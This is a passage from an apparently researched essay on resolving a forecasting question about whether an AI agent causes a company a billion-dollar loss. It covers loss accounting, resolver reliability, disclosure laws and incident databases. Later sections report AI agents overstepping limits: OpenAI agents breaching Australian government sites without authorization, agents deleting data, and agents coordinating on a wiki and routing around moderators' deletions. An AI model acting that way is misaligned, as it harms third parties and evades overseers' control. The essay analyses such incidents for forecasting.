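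Binance promised to absorb the loss itself, according to Hindustan Times' *Binance says it has covered 90% of losses* (2026), and it finished replacing the missing assets on November 13. Replacing them did not reduce the loss. As Financial Watch's *Binance CEO Teng Apologises for $6.3 Billion October Hack* (2026) explains, a customer's balance on an exchange is a claim on the company, so Binance was using its own resources to meet its obligations.

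Binance paid for part of the theft from an emergency fund it had built up from trading fees. The fund now holds $500 million, half its target. It is short only because of that payment, so adding the missing $500 million to the $6.3 billion would count the same loss twice.

Price changes can also confuse the calculation. The Block notes that falling cryptocurrency prices once reduced the value of Binance's reserves by about $13.4 billion in a day, roughly twice the size of the theft, though nobody had stolen anything. It makes sense to value stolen assets at their price when they were taken, because otherwise the loss would keep changing until the question closed.

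### When customers bear the cost

Most of the loss from the CrowdStrike outage fell on other companies. On July 19, 2024, the security software company released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines canceled thousands of flights. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. Delta Air Lines put its own losses at about $500 million and later sued CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike reported about $34 million in costs related to the incident for the quarter from August to October.

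No AI agent was responsible, but even if one of CrowdStrike's own agents had released the update without approval, the question would probably still resolve no. The company was worth over $80 billion, and its staff would have switched the agent on for a legitimate purpose, but nothing in its reported costs comes close to $1 billion. CrowdStrike also gave customers discounts and lost some sales. Its customers' $5.4 billion in losses would count only to the extent that CrowdStrike had to compensate them, and software contracts often limit such payments.

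A software supplier can therefore cause one of the most expensive computer failures in history and itself lose less than a tenth of the required $1 billion. The $5.4 billion figure is not evidence that companies lose over $1 billion from their own mistakes.

The following wording would settle most of these points:

The loss consists of property and money the company lost because of the incident, repair costs, compensation it has paid or owes, and lost profit supported by its accounts. Anything the company has recovered by the closing date reduces the loss, but frozen assets and insurance payments do not. The loss excludes falls in market value and any harm to others that the company does not have to compensate.

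Insurance payments should not be subtracted from the loss because they only change who pays for it. Otherwise, if two companies had the same accident, only the uninsured company's might count.

### Separating the accident from the market

A share price can fall after an accident for unrelated reasons, so analysts usually estimate how it would have moved without the accident. They multiply the movement of a market index over the same days by the share's beta, a measure of how strongly the share normally moves with the index. They attribute the difference between the actual and estimated movement to the accident, provided that no other important news about the company came out at the same time.

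The Block makes a simple version of this comparison. A week after the Binance theft, bitcoin was down 5.9% and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, was down 4.7%, so The Block concludes that the general decline explains most of bitcoin's fall. If bitcoin normally moves one for one with the index, 1.2 percentage points of the fall are unexplained. If it normally moves one and a half times as much, the expected fall was about 7%, slightly more than the actual one. The length of the period also matters. Bitcoin fell 3.5% in the first four hours after the theft, when other news had less time to affect it.

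CrowdStrike's shares fell much more than the market's decline could explain. They lost 11% on the day of the outage, and by August 2 they were down more than a third, while the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite was down about 6%. Even so, they would not have come close to meeting the third threshold. The shares had started 2024 at around $250 and risen to $343 by the day before the outage, so their low point of about $218 was only around a tenth below the year's earlier low. They recovered the full loss within about six months.

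The calculation is harder when the market also falls a long way. Suppose an agent's accident hits a company worth $40 billion, its low for the year. Three months later the company is worth $12 billion, but similar companies have lost 40% of their value. Without the accident, it would probably have been worth $24 billion, above the $20 billion threshold, so the accident is a but-for cause of the fall past 50%. It is less obviously the primary cause, because its share of the decline depends on which effect is subtracted first. If the market's effect is subtracted first, the accident accounts for the drop from $24 billion to $12 billion, or 43% of the total decline. If the accident's effect is subtracted first, it accounts for a drop from $40 billion to $20 billion, or 71%. A resolver can avoid this problem by comparing the two percentage falls. The accident reduced the company's value by 50%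 and the market reduced it by 40%, so the accident was the larger cause.

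## Proof, deadlines and who decides

A resolver can judge only what people can show by the deadline, so the declared answer can differ from what happened. Astral Codex Ten describes an extreme case on Polymarket, where traders bet on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. The criteria named the maps of the Institute for the Study of War, a well-regarded research group, as the deciding source. A few hours before the question resolved, the map changed to falsely show the town under Russian control, and Polymarket resolved the question as yes. The institute later called the change unapproved and fired a staff member.

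A question can resolve no even if the event happened and nobody cheated. Suppose an AI agent destroys the records of a private company worth $15 billion, and the company tells only its lenders and insurers that it has lost $1.2 billion. The event meets all seven conditions of the Manifold question, but nobody can prove it, so the question resolves no.

### How much proof is enough

Manifold's company question requires a preponderance of the evidence, so a claim passes if it is more likely true than not. This standard is sensible for corporate accidents because companies seldom publish their logs. If the question required proof beyond reasonable doubt, even the Kiro outage would probably fail condition 4, although several employees described what the agent did.

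The standard becomes too lenient if the resolver applies it to each condition separately. Suppose the evidence makes three conditions each 70% likely: the agent acted without approval, the loss exceeded $1 billion, and the agent was the primary cause. The other four conditions are certain. Each condition passes, but if the three uncertain ones are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, so the resolver would answer yes when the correct answer is probably no. Legal scholars call this the conjunction problem. In practice the doubts often overlap, since one server log might show both who acted and what caused the loss, and the joint chance could then be as high as 70%.

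A resolver can avoid the problem by considering whether a single incident more likely than not met all the conditions. If three conditions are uncertain, independent and equally likely, each would have to be about 79% likely.

Condition 5 requires a "clear" monetary value, and condition 6 requires that the agent "clearly" caused most of the loss. It is more natural to read these words as emphasis, because the criteria begin by setting one standard for every item. But a strict resolver could read them as requiring near certainty on those two points, so a question writer would do better to leave them out.

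The burden of proof falls on whoever wants the question to resolve yes, because the conditions "need to be established". If nobody posts evidence in the comments, it resolves no, even if the accident was widely reported. Someone would surely post a link to a famous case, but that is less certain for an obscure one, since an early copy of the page shows only seven traders, all betting play money.

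### Which sources count

The company question has no list of acceptable sources, so the creator has to weigh whatever people post, from a court filing to an anonymous message. Manifold's question about AI impersonation accepts only regulatory filings, official press releases, transcripts of earnings calls, and reporting by Reuters, Bloomberg, the Financial Times or The Wall Street Journal.

A closed list makes the answer more predictable but can exclude good evidence, such as testimony in a lawsuit that none of the four outlets covers. The impersonation question also counts only losses that a company explicitly attributes to AI impersonation, so the same loss reported simply as fraud doesn't count.

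For accidents involving agents, that rule would give the company too much control over the answer. Amazon blamed the Kiro outage on "user error", and another company could do the same after a billion-dollar loss. A company's statements are better evidence of how much it lost than of who was at fault. If it admits that its own agent caused the damage, that deserves more weight than a denial, because the company gains little by admitting it.

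Manifold's question about a loss of control accepts official incident databases. A database entry that only repeats a news story doesn't confirm it, and a listing under a definition as broad as the OECD's doesn't establish the size of the loss or its primary cause. The map of Myrnohrad also shows the danger of relying on one source. Unless the company itself admits a decisive fact, the resolver should look for a second source that did not get it from the first.

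### When the evidence arrives

The first published figure can be wrong. Astral Codex Ten describes a market on Kalshi, a US prediction platform, about how many people watched the 2025 Oscars. Kalshi had promised to use the number that a major news source published. Within minutes of the ceremony, the New York Times printed preliminary figures without labeling them as preliminary. It printed higher figures the next day. Kalshi kept the first number, so traders who had predicted the correct one lost.

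Corporate accidents can take much longer to measure. BreachRx's *Modern Cyberattacks Create Hundreds of Simultaneous Reporting Obligations* (2026) covers the attack on Change Healthcare, a US health payments company. The company's disclosures continued for more than 17 months, while the count of people affected grew to about 192.7 million. This delay is not typical, because BreachRx sells software for managing such disclosures and chose five especially serious attacks, but it shows that even a generous deadline will miss some cases.

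If accidents are equally likely throughout the year and proof of the loss takes L months to emerge, the share that can be proved by a December 31 deadline is 1 − L/12. That share is 67% for a four-month delay and 50% for a six-month delay. Accepting evidence through the following June would raise both figures to 100%.

The cost is that forecasters wait longer for their scores and traders for their winnings. That seems worth accepting for a question about large losses. The following wording would separate the date of the accident from the date of the proof:

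The incident must occur in 2026, and anyone may submit evidence until June 30, 2027. If the size of the loss is still uncertain on that date, the resolver uses the best-supported estimate then available. The answer is yes if it is more likely than not that one incident met all the conditions.

### Which laws would produce evidence

Four sets of rules might require someone to report an accident involving an AI agent, but most of them apply to AI developers or keep the reports confidential.

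| Rules | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | Where the report goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rule | Listed companies, including those harmed by their own agents | A cybersecurity incident that matters to shareholders | Four business days after the company decides that it does | A public filing |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the largest AI models | Mainly deaths, injuries or a catastrophe | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A state office, confidentially |
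| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | A state office |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly the provider of the system | Serious harm to people, property, infrastructure or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | Usually 15 days | A national authority |

The US securities rule is the most useful for the company question. Under the rule, the SEC (2023), the US securities regulator, requires listed companies to describe the nature, scope, timing and likely impact of any material cybersecurity incident. A company that doesn't yet know a required detail must amend its filing later. The Attorney General can delay publication if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

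The SEC's rule can cover accidents as well as attacks. It defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorized occurrence that jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a company's systems or information. In reply to a commenter, the SEC said that an accidental occurrence is generally an unauthorized one. An agent that deletes its owner's booking database therefore seems to qualify. A pricing agent that undercharges customers probably does not, because the systems and data remain intact. That loss might first appear in the company's ordinary accounts.

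The rule has no dollar threshold either. An incident is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important, and the company has to weigh both quantitative and qualitative effects. A $1 billion loss might not be material to a company worth $4 trillion if the accident had no wider consequences. The largest companies, which can most easily lose $1 billion, are therefore also the most likely to have no duty to report such a loss.

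A company can file on time and still be too late for the Manifold market. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from a company that sells data on securities filings, points out that the four-day filing period starts when the affected company decides the incident is material, which can be days or weeks after the discovery. If it decides this on Monday, December 28, 2026, it can wait until January 4, 2027, to file, because New Year's Day and the weekend do not count. The market will have closed by then.

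Voluntary filings can also contain evidence. *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025), from the US law firm Greenberg Traurig, counted 41 companies that had disclosed cybersecurity incidents since April 2024. Only 15 used the mandatory item, and 26 used a voluntary one. Neither kind of filing has to state whether an AI agent ran the damaging command or whether a person approved it. If the invented freight company reported its deleted database, the filing would help establish the date and the loss but might not settle condition 4.

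This source of evidence may shrink. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* lists comments from 2025 on a petition to abolish the mandatory incident report. In May 2026, the SEC proposed letting companies publish one half-yearly report in place of three quarterly ones, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026). A company that chose this and lost money in July might not show the loss in its accounts until the following year. A&O Shearman expects final rules on parts of the SEC's agenda in early 2027, so the change would affect later versions of the question.

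California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, would not require the freight company to report a loss of any size, because the company only uses a model that somebody else developed. The model's developer might have to report the accident if it met the law's definition of a catastrophe, which includes certain incidents that cause over $1 billion in property damage. The public would not see that report, because California plans to publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, the day after the Manifold question closes.

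The EU's AI Act applies somewhat more broadly, because a company that builds a high-risk system for its own use counts as its provider. A company that uses another firm's high-risk system also has to alert the provider and the authorities if it identifies a serious incident. But the high-risk category is for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and would not normally include an agent that tidies customer records.

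Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the duty to report incidents with high-risk systems was to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, in most cases to December 2027 at the latest. A forecaster should check which timetable applies before expecting any reports, though the authorities would not normally publish them. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

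CIRCIA, a 2022 US law for companies in critical infrastructure, also has a broad reach. Once the US cybersecurity agency adopts the detailed rules, these companies will have to report major cyber incidents to it within 72 hours. The SEC notes that those reports will stay confidential except in anonymized form, so the government could know about an accident that a resolver cannot prove.

### Who applies the criteria

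Even professional resolvers can disagree about the same event when a word is left undefined. The law firm Steptoe describes a dispute over whether the rapper Cardi B "performed" at the Super Bowl in February 2026. She danced and mouthed lyrics during the halftime show but had no microphone. Traders had staked about $57 million on the question on Polymarket and Kalshi. Polymarket resolved it as yes. Kalshi's rules excluded dancing without singing, but it was unclear whether she had sung, so Kalshi used its discretion and paid both sides at the last price, 26 cents for yes and 74 cents for no. One trader complained to a federal regulator and sought about $3,700.

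The word "action" in condition 4 could cause a similar dispute if an agent did its damage by sending messages. Defining the word in advance is the best remedy, but no set of criteria covers every case, so it also matters who decides.

A **question's author** knows best what it was meant to capture. In the company question, the author also promised not to trade, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But one person can misread a technical report or lose interest, and forecasters have to guess how that person thinks.

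**Platform staff** can apply the same rules to many questions. Astral Codex Ten estimates that Kalshi resolves nearly 5,000 markets a month. A staff member with good judgment can resolve a market quickly when the facts are simple, but an accident like the one at PocketOS would take much more work. Staff also have to consider customer complaints, and splitting the payment, as Kalshi did, leaves a forecasting question without an answer.

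Polymarket uses a **token vote**. Owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA stake their coins on an answer, and those on the losing side forfeit coins to the winners. Each voter therefore wants to match the majority, which usually means voting for the truth because everyone expects the others to do so. Astral Codex Ten describes a clear failure in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States. Traders who had bet on yes pushed for a vote when few voters were active and Polymarket's employees were away. An employee recommended no with two minutes left, saw that it was too late, and switched to yes. The final vote was 99% yes, although there had been no full agreement.

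A **panel named in advance** suits the company question better, because judging that question requires knowledge of software, accounting and law. If three members each had a 10% chance of error and erred independently, the majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. In practice their errors would not be fully independent, because an ambiguous word can mislead all three. The panel would also cost more than most play-money questions justify.

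A **language model** is cheap and has no money at stake, but it makes mistakes of its own.

### An automated resolver put to the test

The automated resolver used by Bosse and colleagues made four mistakes in a checked sample of 100 questions. To produce the questions, AI agents first drafted 14,073 from 2,500 short texts, mostly news articles. Other agents then rated each question for quality, ambiguity and whether a program could resolve it. The team kept only questions with the top rating on all three and removed duplicates, which left 1,499. These questions closed by the end of 2025, and the resolver started work on January 15, 2026, so even the last events had two weeks to appear in the news.

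Three questions in the checked sample could not be resolved, one of them because the US government had stopped collecting the data during a shutdown. The resolver recognized only one of the three as unresolvable. Its only other mistakes were one false yes and one false no.

To turn these counts into rates, Bosse and colleagues assumed beforehand that every possible rate was equally likely. This has the same effect as adding one failure and one success to the sample:

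- Unresolvable questions: (3 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 3.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%.
- Resolver errors: (4 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

The sample is too small to establish Bosse and colleagues' conclusion that their system writes resolvable questions more reliably than Metaculus. Metaculus annuls about 8% of its questions, and that rate lies inside the interval. Outside forecasters who read 149 of the system's questions also rejected 12 of them (8.1%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

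Voting by several models helped less than it might seem. The two Gemini agents with identical instructions disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the differently instructed one on 100 to 102. Similar resolvers tend to make the same mistakes, which is also a reason to choose panel members with different backgrounds. None of the three Gemini agents would have annulled any question on its own.

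The resolver had most trouble proving that something had not happened. In one case, it had to determine whether the US government had added at least five names connected with Venezuela to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents found no news of this and wrongly treated the lack of news as proof that it hadn't happened. For the company question, a lack of news is good evidence that no listed company has lost half its value, because such a fall would be widely reported, but poor evidence that nobody approved an agent's command, because a company can easily keep that private. Newer models may make fewer errors, but they still won't have access to logs that the company hasn't released.

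### How errors change the forecast

A forecaster who wants to predict the declared answer has to allow for mistakes in both directions. Let p be the probability that a qualifying event really happens, s the chance that a real event gets credit, and f the chance that the question resolves yes when no such event has happened. Then:

P(yes) = p·s + (1 − p)·f

Suppose p is 5%, s is 60% and f is 3%. An s of 60% is plausible if proof takes four months to emerge, so that two thirds of real events are provable in time, and the resolver accepts nine tenths of those. Real events contribute 0.05 × 0.60 = 3.0 percentage points, and false alarms contribute 0.95 × 0.03 = 2.85. The total is about 5.9%, and about half of it comes from false alarms. It is close to the true 5% only because the false alarms and the missed events nearly cancel out.

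The rarer the event, the more the false alarms matter:

| Chance of a real event | From real events | From false alarms | Chance of a yes | Share due to error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 points | 3.0 points | 3.6% | 83% |
| 5% | 3.0 points | 2.9 points | 5.9% | 49% |
| 20% | 12.0 points | 2.4 points | 14.4% | 17% |

When p is 5%, raising f by one percentage point raises the forecast by 0.95 points, but raising s by one point raises it by only 0.05. A forecaster should therefore spend more time on what could produce a false yes than on how a real accident might go unnoticed. The obvious candidate for a false yes in 2026 is the Binance theft, so f depends mostly on how this creator would read condition 3.

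The sample that Bosse and colleagues checked gives a rough comparison. If about 29 of the 100 questions should have resolved yes, as in the full set, one missed yes implies an s of about 97%, and one false yes among the rest implies an f of about 1.4%. Each estimate depends on a single error, so the real error rates could easily be several times higher or lower. The questions had also passed a strict filter for being easy to resolve, which the company question would probably fail.

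One can also reverse the formula to estimate p from a market price:

p = (P(yes) − f) / (s − f)

With the same error rates, a price of 10% would imply a 12% chance of a real event. A price below 3% would imply a negative chance, so the traders must expect fewer false alarms than the formula assumes.

The errors also affect anyone who later uses resolved questions as data. In the example with a p of 5%, a yes resolution has only a 51% chance of referring to a real qualifying event. If a later evidence deadline and clearer criteria raised s to 90% and lowered f to 1%, the chance of a yes resolution would fall slightly, to about 5.5%, but the chance that it referred to a real qualifying event would rise to 83%.

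## What incident records count and what they miss

A base rate for agent accidents has to come from lists of past accidents, and nobody has compiled such a list for the Manifold question. The existing lists are mainly for researchers, policymakers and security engineers, who want to know what kinds of failure occur. A forecaster needs to know what a list's compilers counted before using a number from it.

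### Five public records

The AI Incident Database (AIID) and AIAAIC are general collections of publicly reported cases. AIAAIC covers incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recorded the size of both collections on June 17, 2026. The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its incidents from AIID and adds labels for cause, type of risk and severity, so adding its count to AIID's would count the same events twice.

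| Record | One entry is | Source | What qualifies | Latest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An incident | Public reports | A deployed AI system caused harm or drew controversy | 1,505 |
| AIAAIC | An incident or controversy | Public sources | The same, with algorithms and automation included | 2,249 |
| OECD monitor | An incident or hazard | Groups of news articles | Language models judge that the event meets the OECD's definitions | About 10 or 30 new entries a day |
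| MIT AI Incident Tracker | An AIID incident with extra labels | AIID | The incident is in AIID | No incidents beyond AIID's |
| Agent Incident Registry | An event, campaign or vulnerability | 17 kinds of public source | The case involves something specific to agents, such as tool use | 487 |

The OECD monitor relies on language models at almost every step. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service groups articles about the same event and sends the monitor about 1,000 AI-related groups a day. A small OpenAI model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then classify each article separately, and the monitor uses the most common label. Another model writes the summary and rates the severity from three of the articles. The OECD does not independently verify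 the information.

The OECD monitor's methodology page lists around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another, which works out to about 3,700 or 11,000 entries a year. The OECD also changed its method in November 2024 and is still relabeling older entries, so an increase across that date may not reflect a real rise in incidents or hazards.

Many entries are unrelated to corporate losses. OECD's *Chinese Propagandists Use ChatGPT for Anti-Tariff Influence Campaigns in US* (2026), for example, counts as an incident because propaganda harms communities, although OpenAI said the campaigns had minimal impact.

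### What is in the Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry is the closest of the five to the Manifold question because it covers only agents and related systems. Kumar and colleagues collected 602 candidates from incident databases, security advisories, court records, news reports and other sources, then merged them into 487 records. They set aside another 52 leads because they could not retrieve a supporting source. Every record includes an exact quotation from a source, which proves that somebody made the claim but not that every detail is true.

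Whether a record involves realized harm, meaning a consequence that a real party suffered, depends mostly on how the event became public:

| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| In the wild: someone observed an actual attack or attempt | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure: something went wrong without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure: someone reported a weakness in a product so that it could be fixed | 199 | 2 |
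| Research demonstration: researchers showed that an attack works | 86 | 3 |

The 87 harmful safety failures are the most relevant group, because the Manifold question excludes hostile use. But in 10 of them, the agent did not take the harmful action. Another 43 involve systems without generative AI, such as conventional robotaxis. That leaves 34 cases in which a generative AI agent acted, nobody attacked it and a real party suffered harm. These cases count harm of any size to anyone, so they could include a hobbyist losing some files.

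Sorting the 34 cases by cost would help, but so few sources give the size of the financial loss that Kumar and colleagues left that field of the registry out of their analysis. For the same reason, they could not analyze how much authority the agent had or whether anyone could reverse the damage. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not show whether any safeguards worked.

One curator assigned or settled all the original labels. A second person reviewed every record but could see those labels, so the review does not measure how often two people would independently agree. Kumar and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest in that their employer sells security products for agents and benefits if agents look dangerous. Requiring a quotation makes it hard to invent cases, but the choice of which cases to look for and how to label borderline ones could still be biased.

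### Why 24% is not a failure rate

Kumar and colleagues' main analysis covers the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realized harm. Because the records are of publicly disclosed events, not agent runs, the 24% does not measure how often agents cause harm. A company whose agent tidies records every night for a year without trouble does not appear in the registry.

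The share of records with realized harm also depends on who publishes. The largest source, a security research website called Embrace the Red, accounts for 75 of the 336 records, and none of the 75 involved realized harm. Without that site, the share would be 31%. If it had published twice as many demonstrations, the share would be 20%, even though agents would be no safer. Leaving out the ten largest sources raises the share to 40%.

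The mix of sources also explains much of the registry's rise in realized harm from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems. Kumar and colleagues used the full catalog to compare levels of autonomy with the same mix of disclosure routes. The shares were then 42% for assistants, 41% for approval-gated copilots, 34% for semi-autonomous systems and 45% for fully autonomous ones. Autonomy may still matter a great deal, but we can't tell how much from these records.

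Aviation safety has a similar problem. NASA merges voluntary reports from pilots and others into a list of unique incidents, and warns that the list cannot be used to estimate how often such incidents happen. Aviation has separate statistics on the number of flights, but there is no comparable public count of agent runs.

### The 695 failures in AIAAIC and AIID

Wang and colleagues started with the general databases instead. AIAAIC and AIID together had 3,754 records, including duplicates. To find the ones about agents, the researchers searched for 98 agent products by name, for the tag "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot", which returned 979 records. They removed 29 duplicates and excluded 255 cases, for example because no agent was involved or no actual failure occurred. They then studied the remaining 695 incidents.

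They also checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had not picked out, and found that 23 (8.2%) belonged in the study. If that rate holds for all 2,775 such records, the search missed about 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter of the relevant cases already in the database.

The count of 695 incidents is much too high for the Manifold question. Wang and colleagues define an agent as an AI system that perceives inputs, reasons about them with some autonomy and acts toward a user's goals. Their cases include companion chatbots that harassed users and a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. In 453 cases, the user took part in each of the AI system's contributions. The other 242 involved high autonomy, but they include cases where a person approved the agent's proposals, and those cases could fail condition 4.

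Neither database records how autonomous the agent was, whether there was a human checkpoint, whether the outcome was reversible, or who bore the harm. So a forecaster who wants to know how many of the 242 cases resemble the freight company's accident has to read each one.

### Estimating the incidents that both databases missed

Wang and colleagues compared 20 AIAAIC incidents and 16 AIID incidents that had "agent" in their titles, and found only six in both groups. They concluded that neither database was enough by itself. The same numbers can be used to roughly estimate the total number of such incidents through a method called capture-recapture. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the fish in one catch and checking how many of them turn up in a second.

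AIAAIC's group contained 6 of the 16 AIID incidents, or 37.5%. If it also contained 37.5% of all such incidents, the total would be:

20 × 16 / 6 ≈ 53

The two groups together contain 30 different incidents, so about 23 of the estimated 53 would be missing from both. This estimate is very uncertain because only six incidents appear in both groups. A standard correction for small samples lowers the estimated total to 50, with an approximate 95% interval from the 30 known incidents to about 72.

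The method assumes that an incident in one database is no more likely than any other to be in the second. That is probably false, because both databases depend on public reports and are therefore more likely to include famous incidents. This increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

Suppose there were 100 incidents, 20 famous and 80 obscure. Each database includes half of the famous ones and an eighth of the obscure ones, so each has 20 incidents. The expected overlap is 5 famous incidents and 1.25 obscure ones, for a total of 6.25. The formula then gives an estimated total of 20 × 20 / 6.25 = 64, which is 36 too few. An accident that a company keeps secret is even harder to account for, because it can't appear in either database.

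Differences in titles could instead make the total too large. AIAAIC's title for the Replit deletion refers to an "AI coding assistant", so a search for "agent" would not find it. If AIID used "agent" for the same incident, someone comparing titles would miss the match and count the incident twice.

The estimate also varies widely with the set of incidents used. Wang and colleagues' 979 candidates included only 29 duplicates, so the same formula gives a total of more than 7,000. That would mean the databases contain only about 13% of the relevant incidents, compared with 56% based on the smaller set. The larger set is a poor basis for the method because the researchers took their list of product names from AIAAIC alone and may have missed some duplicates. Still, a forecaster correcting for missing incidents could justify multiplying the known number by two or by almost eight, depending on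 the set.

### Silence and late discovery

Companies have little reason to publicize their own accidents. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the safety of its agent tests. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times in internal tests and had made only 27 of those cases public, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). If that is correct, about two thirds of the cases were missing from the public record, even though OpenAI is closely watched. Losing control of an agent in a test doesn't necessarily cost the company money, so the share of expensive accidents that stay secret could be quite different.

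Outsiders sometimes discover incidents that a company has not announced. Fortune (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board. When the moderators began deleting the pages, one agent posted a workaround for the others on a backup page. Researchers found that the activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses connected with OpenAI, and inferred that employees had probably noticed the agents and shut them down. OpenAI apparently chose not to disclose the episode.

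A company may also take months to discover an accident. OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the prime minister said officials learned of it almost three months later (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). OpenAI did not discover another June intrusion, into a New South Wales government website, until September 29. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that the company was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data and expected the work to take months. A count of 2026 incidents made in December 2026 will therefore probably be too low, even for companies that intend to disclose everything they find.

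Some companies may never detect their AI accidents. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, only 16% of respondents were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to AI agents, and 44% had little or no confidence.

Surveys suggest that small incidents are far more common than they appear in public records. Claw Times reports on another survey by the same group and the security company Token Security, in which 65% of organizations said AI agents had caused at least one cybersecurity incident in the past 12 months, and 35% of respondents cited financial losses as a consequence. If the 35% refers only to organizations with incidents, nearly a quarter of all those surveyed lost money. Respondents may have defined incidents loosely, and Token Security has a commercial interest in the result. But even if the true share were a tenth as large, thousands of companies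 worldwide could have had losses that never appeared in a database.

Incident records are less likely to miss billion-dollar accidents than small ones. A company can absorb a $50,000 loss without telling anyone, but a listed company would have trouble hiding a $1 billion loss from its shareholders. The correction for unreported incidents should therefore be much smaller for the Manifold question than for agent accidents in general. However, a company could more easily hide that an agent was responsible, for example by reporting a "software error".

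### Publicity, duplicates and missing denominators

Publicity also affects which kinds of accident people record. An agent that deletes a database in nine seconds makes a better story than one that slightly misprices a product for five months. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026), of the security company Cyera, classify 137 cases of real-world damage, including 65 of deleted data and code and 19 of financial harm. Deletions may be more common, but they are also easier to notice and more entertaining to read about. Incident databases that rely on English-language sources will also miss more of the accidents that happen outside English-speaking countries.

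A famous case can then appear in several places. The PocketOS deletion has entries in both AIID and the OECD monitor, and Halamish and Tokarev, who drew on both sources, also describe it. The OECD adds articles to an existing event for only four days and acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events. This is a serious limitation for a story like the Hugging Face break-in, which was still in the news four months later.

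Copies can also preserve early mistakes. More than a month after the PocketOS accident, Halamish and Tokarev wrote that some recent data was permanently lost, although Railway had recovered it.

None of the five records includes how many companies use agents or how often those agents run, which makes trends hard to interpret. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and then a sharp rise from December, which they attribute to the spread of coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor. If agent runs grew twentyfold while accidents grew tenfold, each run would be half as risky, but a company with twenty times as many runs would still have ten times as many accidents. The Manifold question therefore depends on both the number of runs and the risk per run.

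### The largest documented loss without an attacker

Most documented losses from agents are tiny compared with $1 billion. Halamish and Tokarev used a language model and manual review to narrow 7,246 public reports to 344 verified cases relevant to companies. They say 188 of these involved no outside attacker, although their published categories total 218. The largest bills they name are three of $47,000 each, all from agents stuck in loops. One of those agents made 2.3 million calls to an outside service in one weekend.

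*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes a slightly larger case from a report by Google Cloud and its security subsidiary Mandiant. A financial company had an agent correct errors in its accounts. The agent repeatedly tried to fix a corrupted empty value, making more than 15,000 expensive API calls in under an hour. The calls cost about $50,000, so it would take 20,000 such accidents to reach the threshold.

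There are three much larger figures that a forecaster should not use:

- **The $500 million Claude bill.** Futurism relays an Axios report that an unnamed company spent this much on Anthropic's models in one month because it had not limited its employees' use. The claim comes from one consultant, and it describes uncontrolled spending by people, not an accident caused by an agent.
- **Apple's $95 million settlement.** Wang and colleagues include a lawsuit alleging that Apple's voice assistant Siri recorded conversations without permission. Apple settled without admitting liability, and the case does not involve a large language model executing commands.
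- **The Australian telecom bot.** In an AIID case from 2018, a company's bot kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff tried to stop it, allegedly at a cost of millions. This is very close to the kind of accident the Manifold creator has in mind, but the bot predates today's large language models and would almost certainly fail condition 7.

The best candidate for the largest documented loss is the cost to OpenAI of investigating its own agents after the Hugging Face break-in. By early August 2026, the company had used 3 million GPU hours on the investigation (one GPU hour is an hour's use of one AI chip). In *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, Forlini (2026) reports that three infrastructure experts valued this time at $4 million to $15 million, depending on the chips, and considers about $7 million a safe guess. If OpenAI took the computing time from its research budget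 instead of buying more, the loss is delayed research, which is harder to value.

Costs kept growing as the company looked for other incidents. In early October, *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (Kitson, 2026) and *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reported that the wider review was costing more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI has not published a total. If the review cost $500,000 a day for the ten weeks from late September to early December, the total would be $35 million, or $50 million with the highest estimate for the earlier work.

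That $50 million is about a thousand times the accounting agent's bill, but only 5% of the $1 billion threshold. The true cost could be higher, because OpenAI planned to use more computing power for the review and the $50 million excludes staff time, legal fees and any penalties from the California lawsuit. But at $500,000 a day, the review would have to run for about five and a half years to cost $1 billion.

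## From records to a probability

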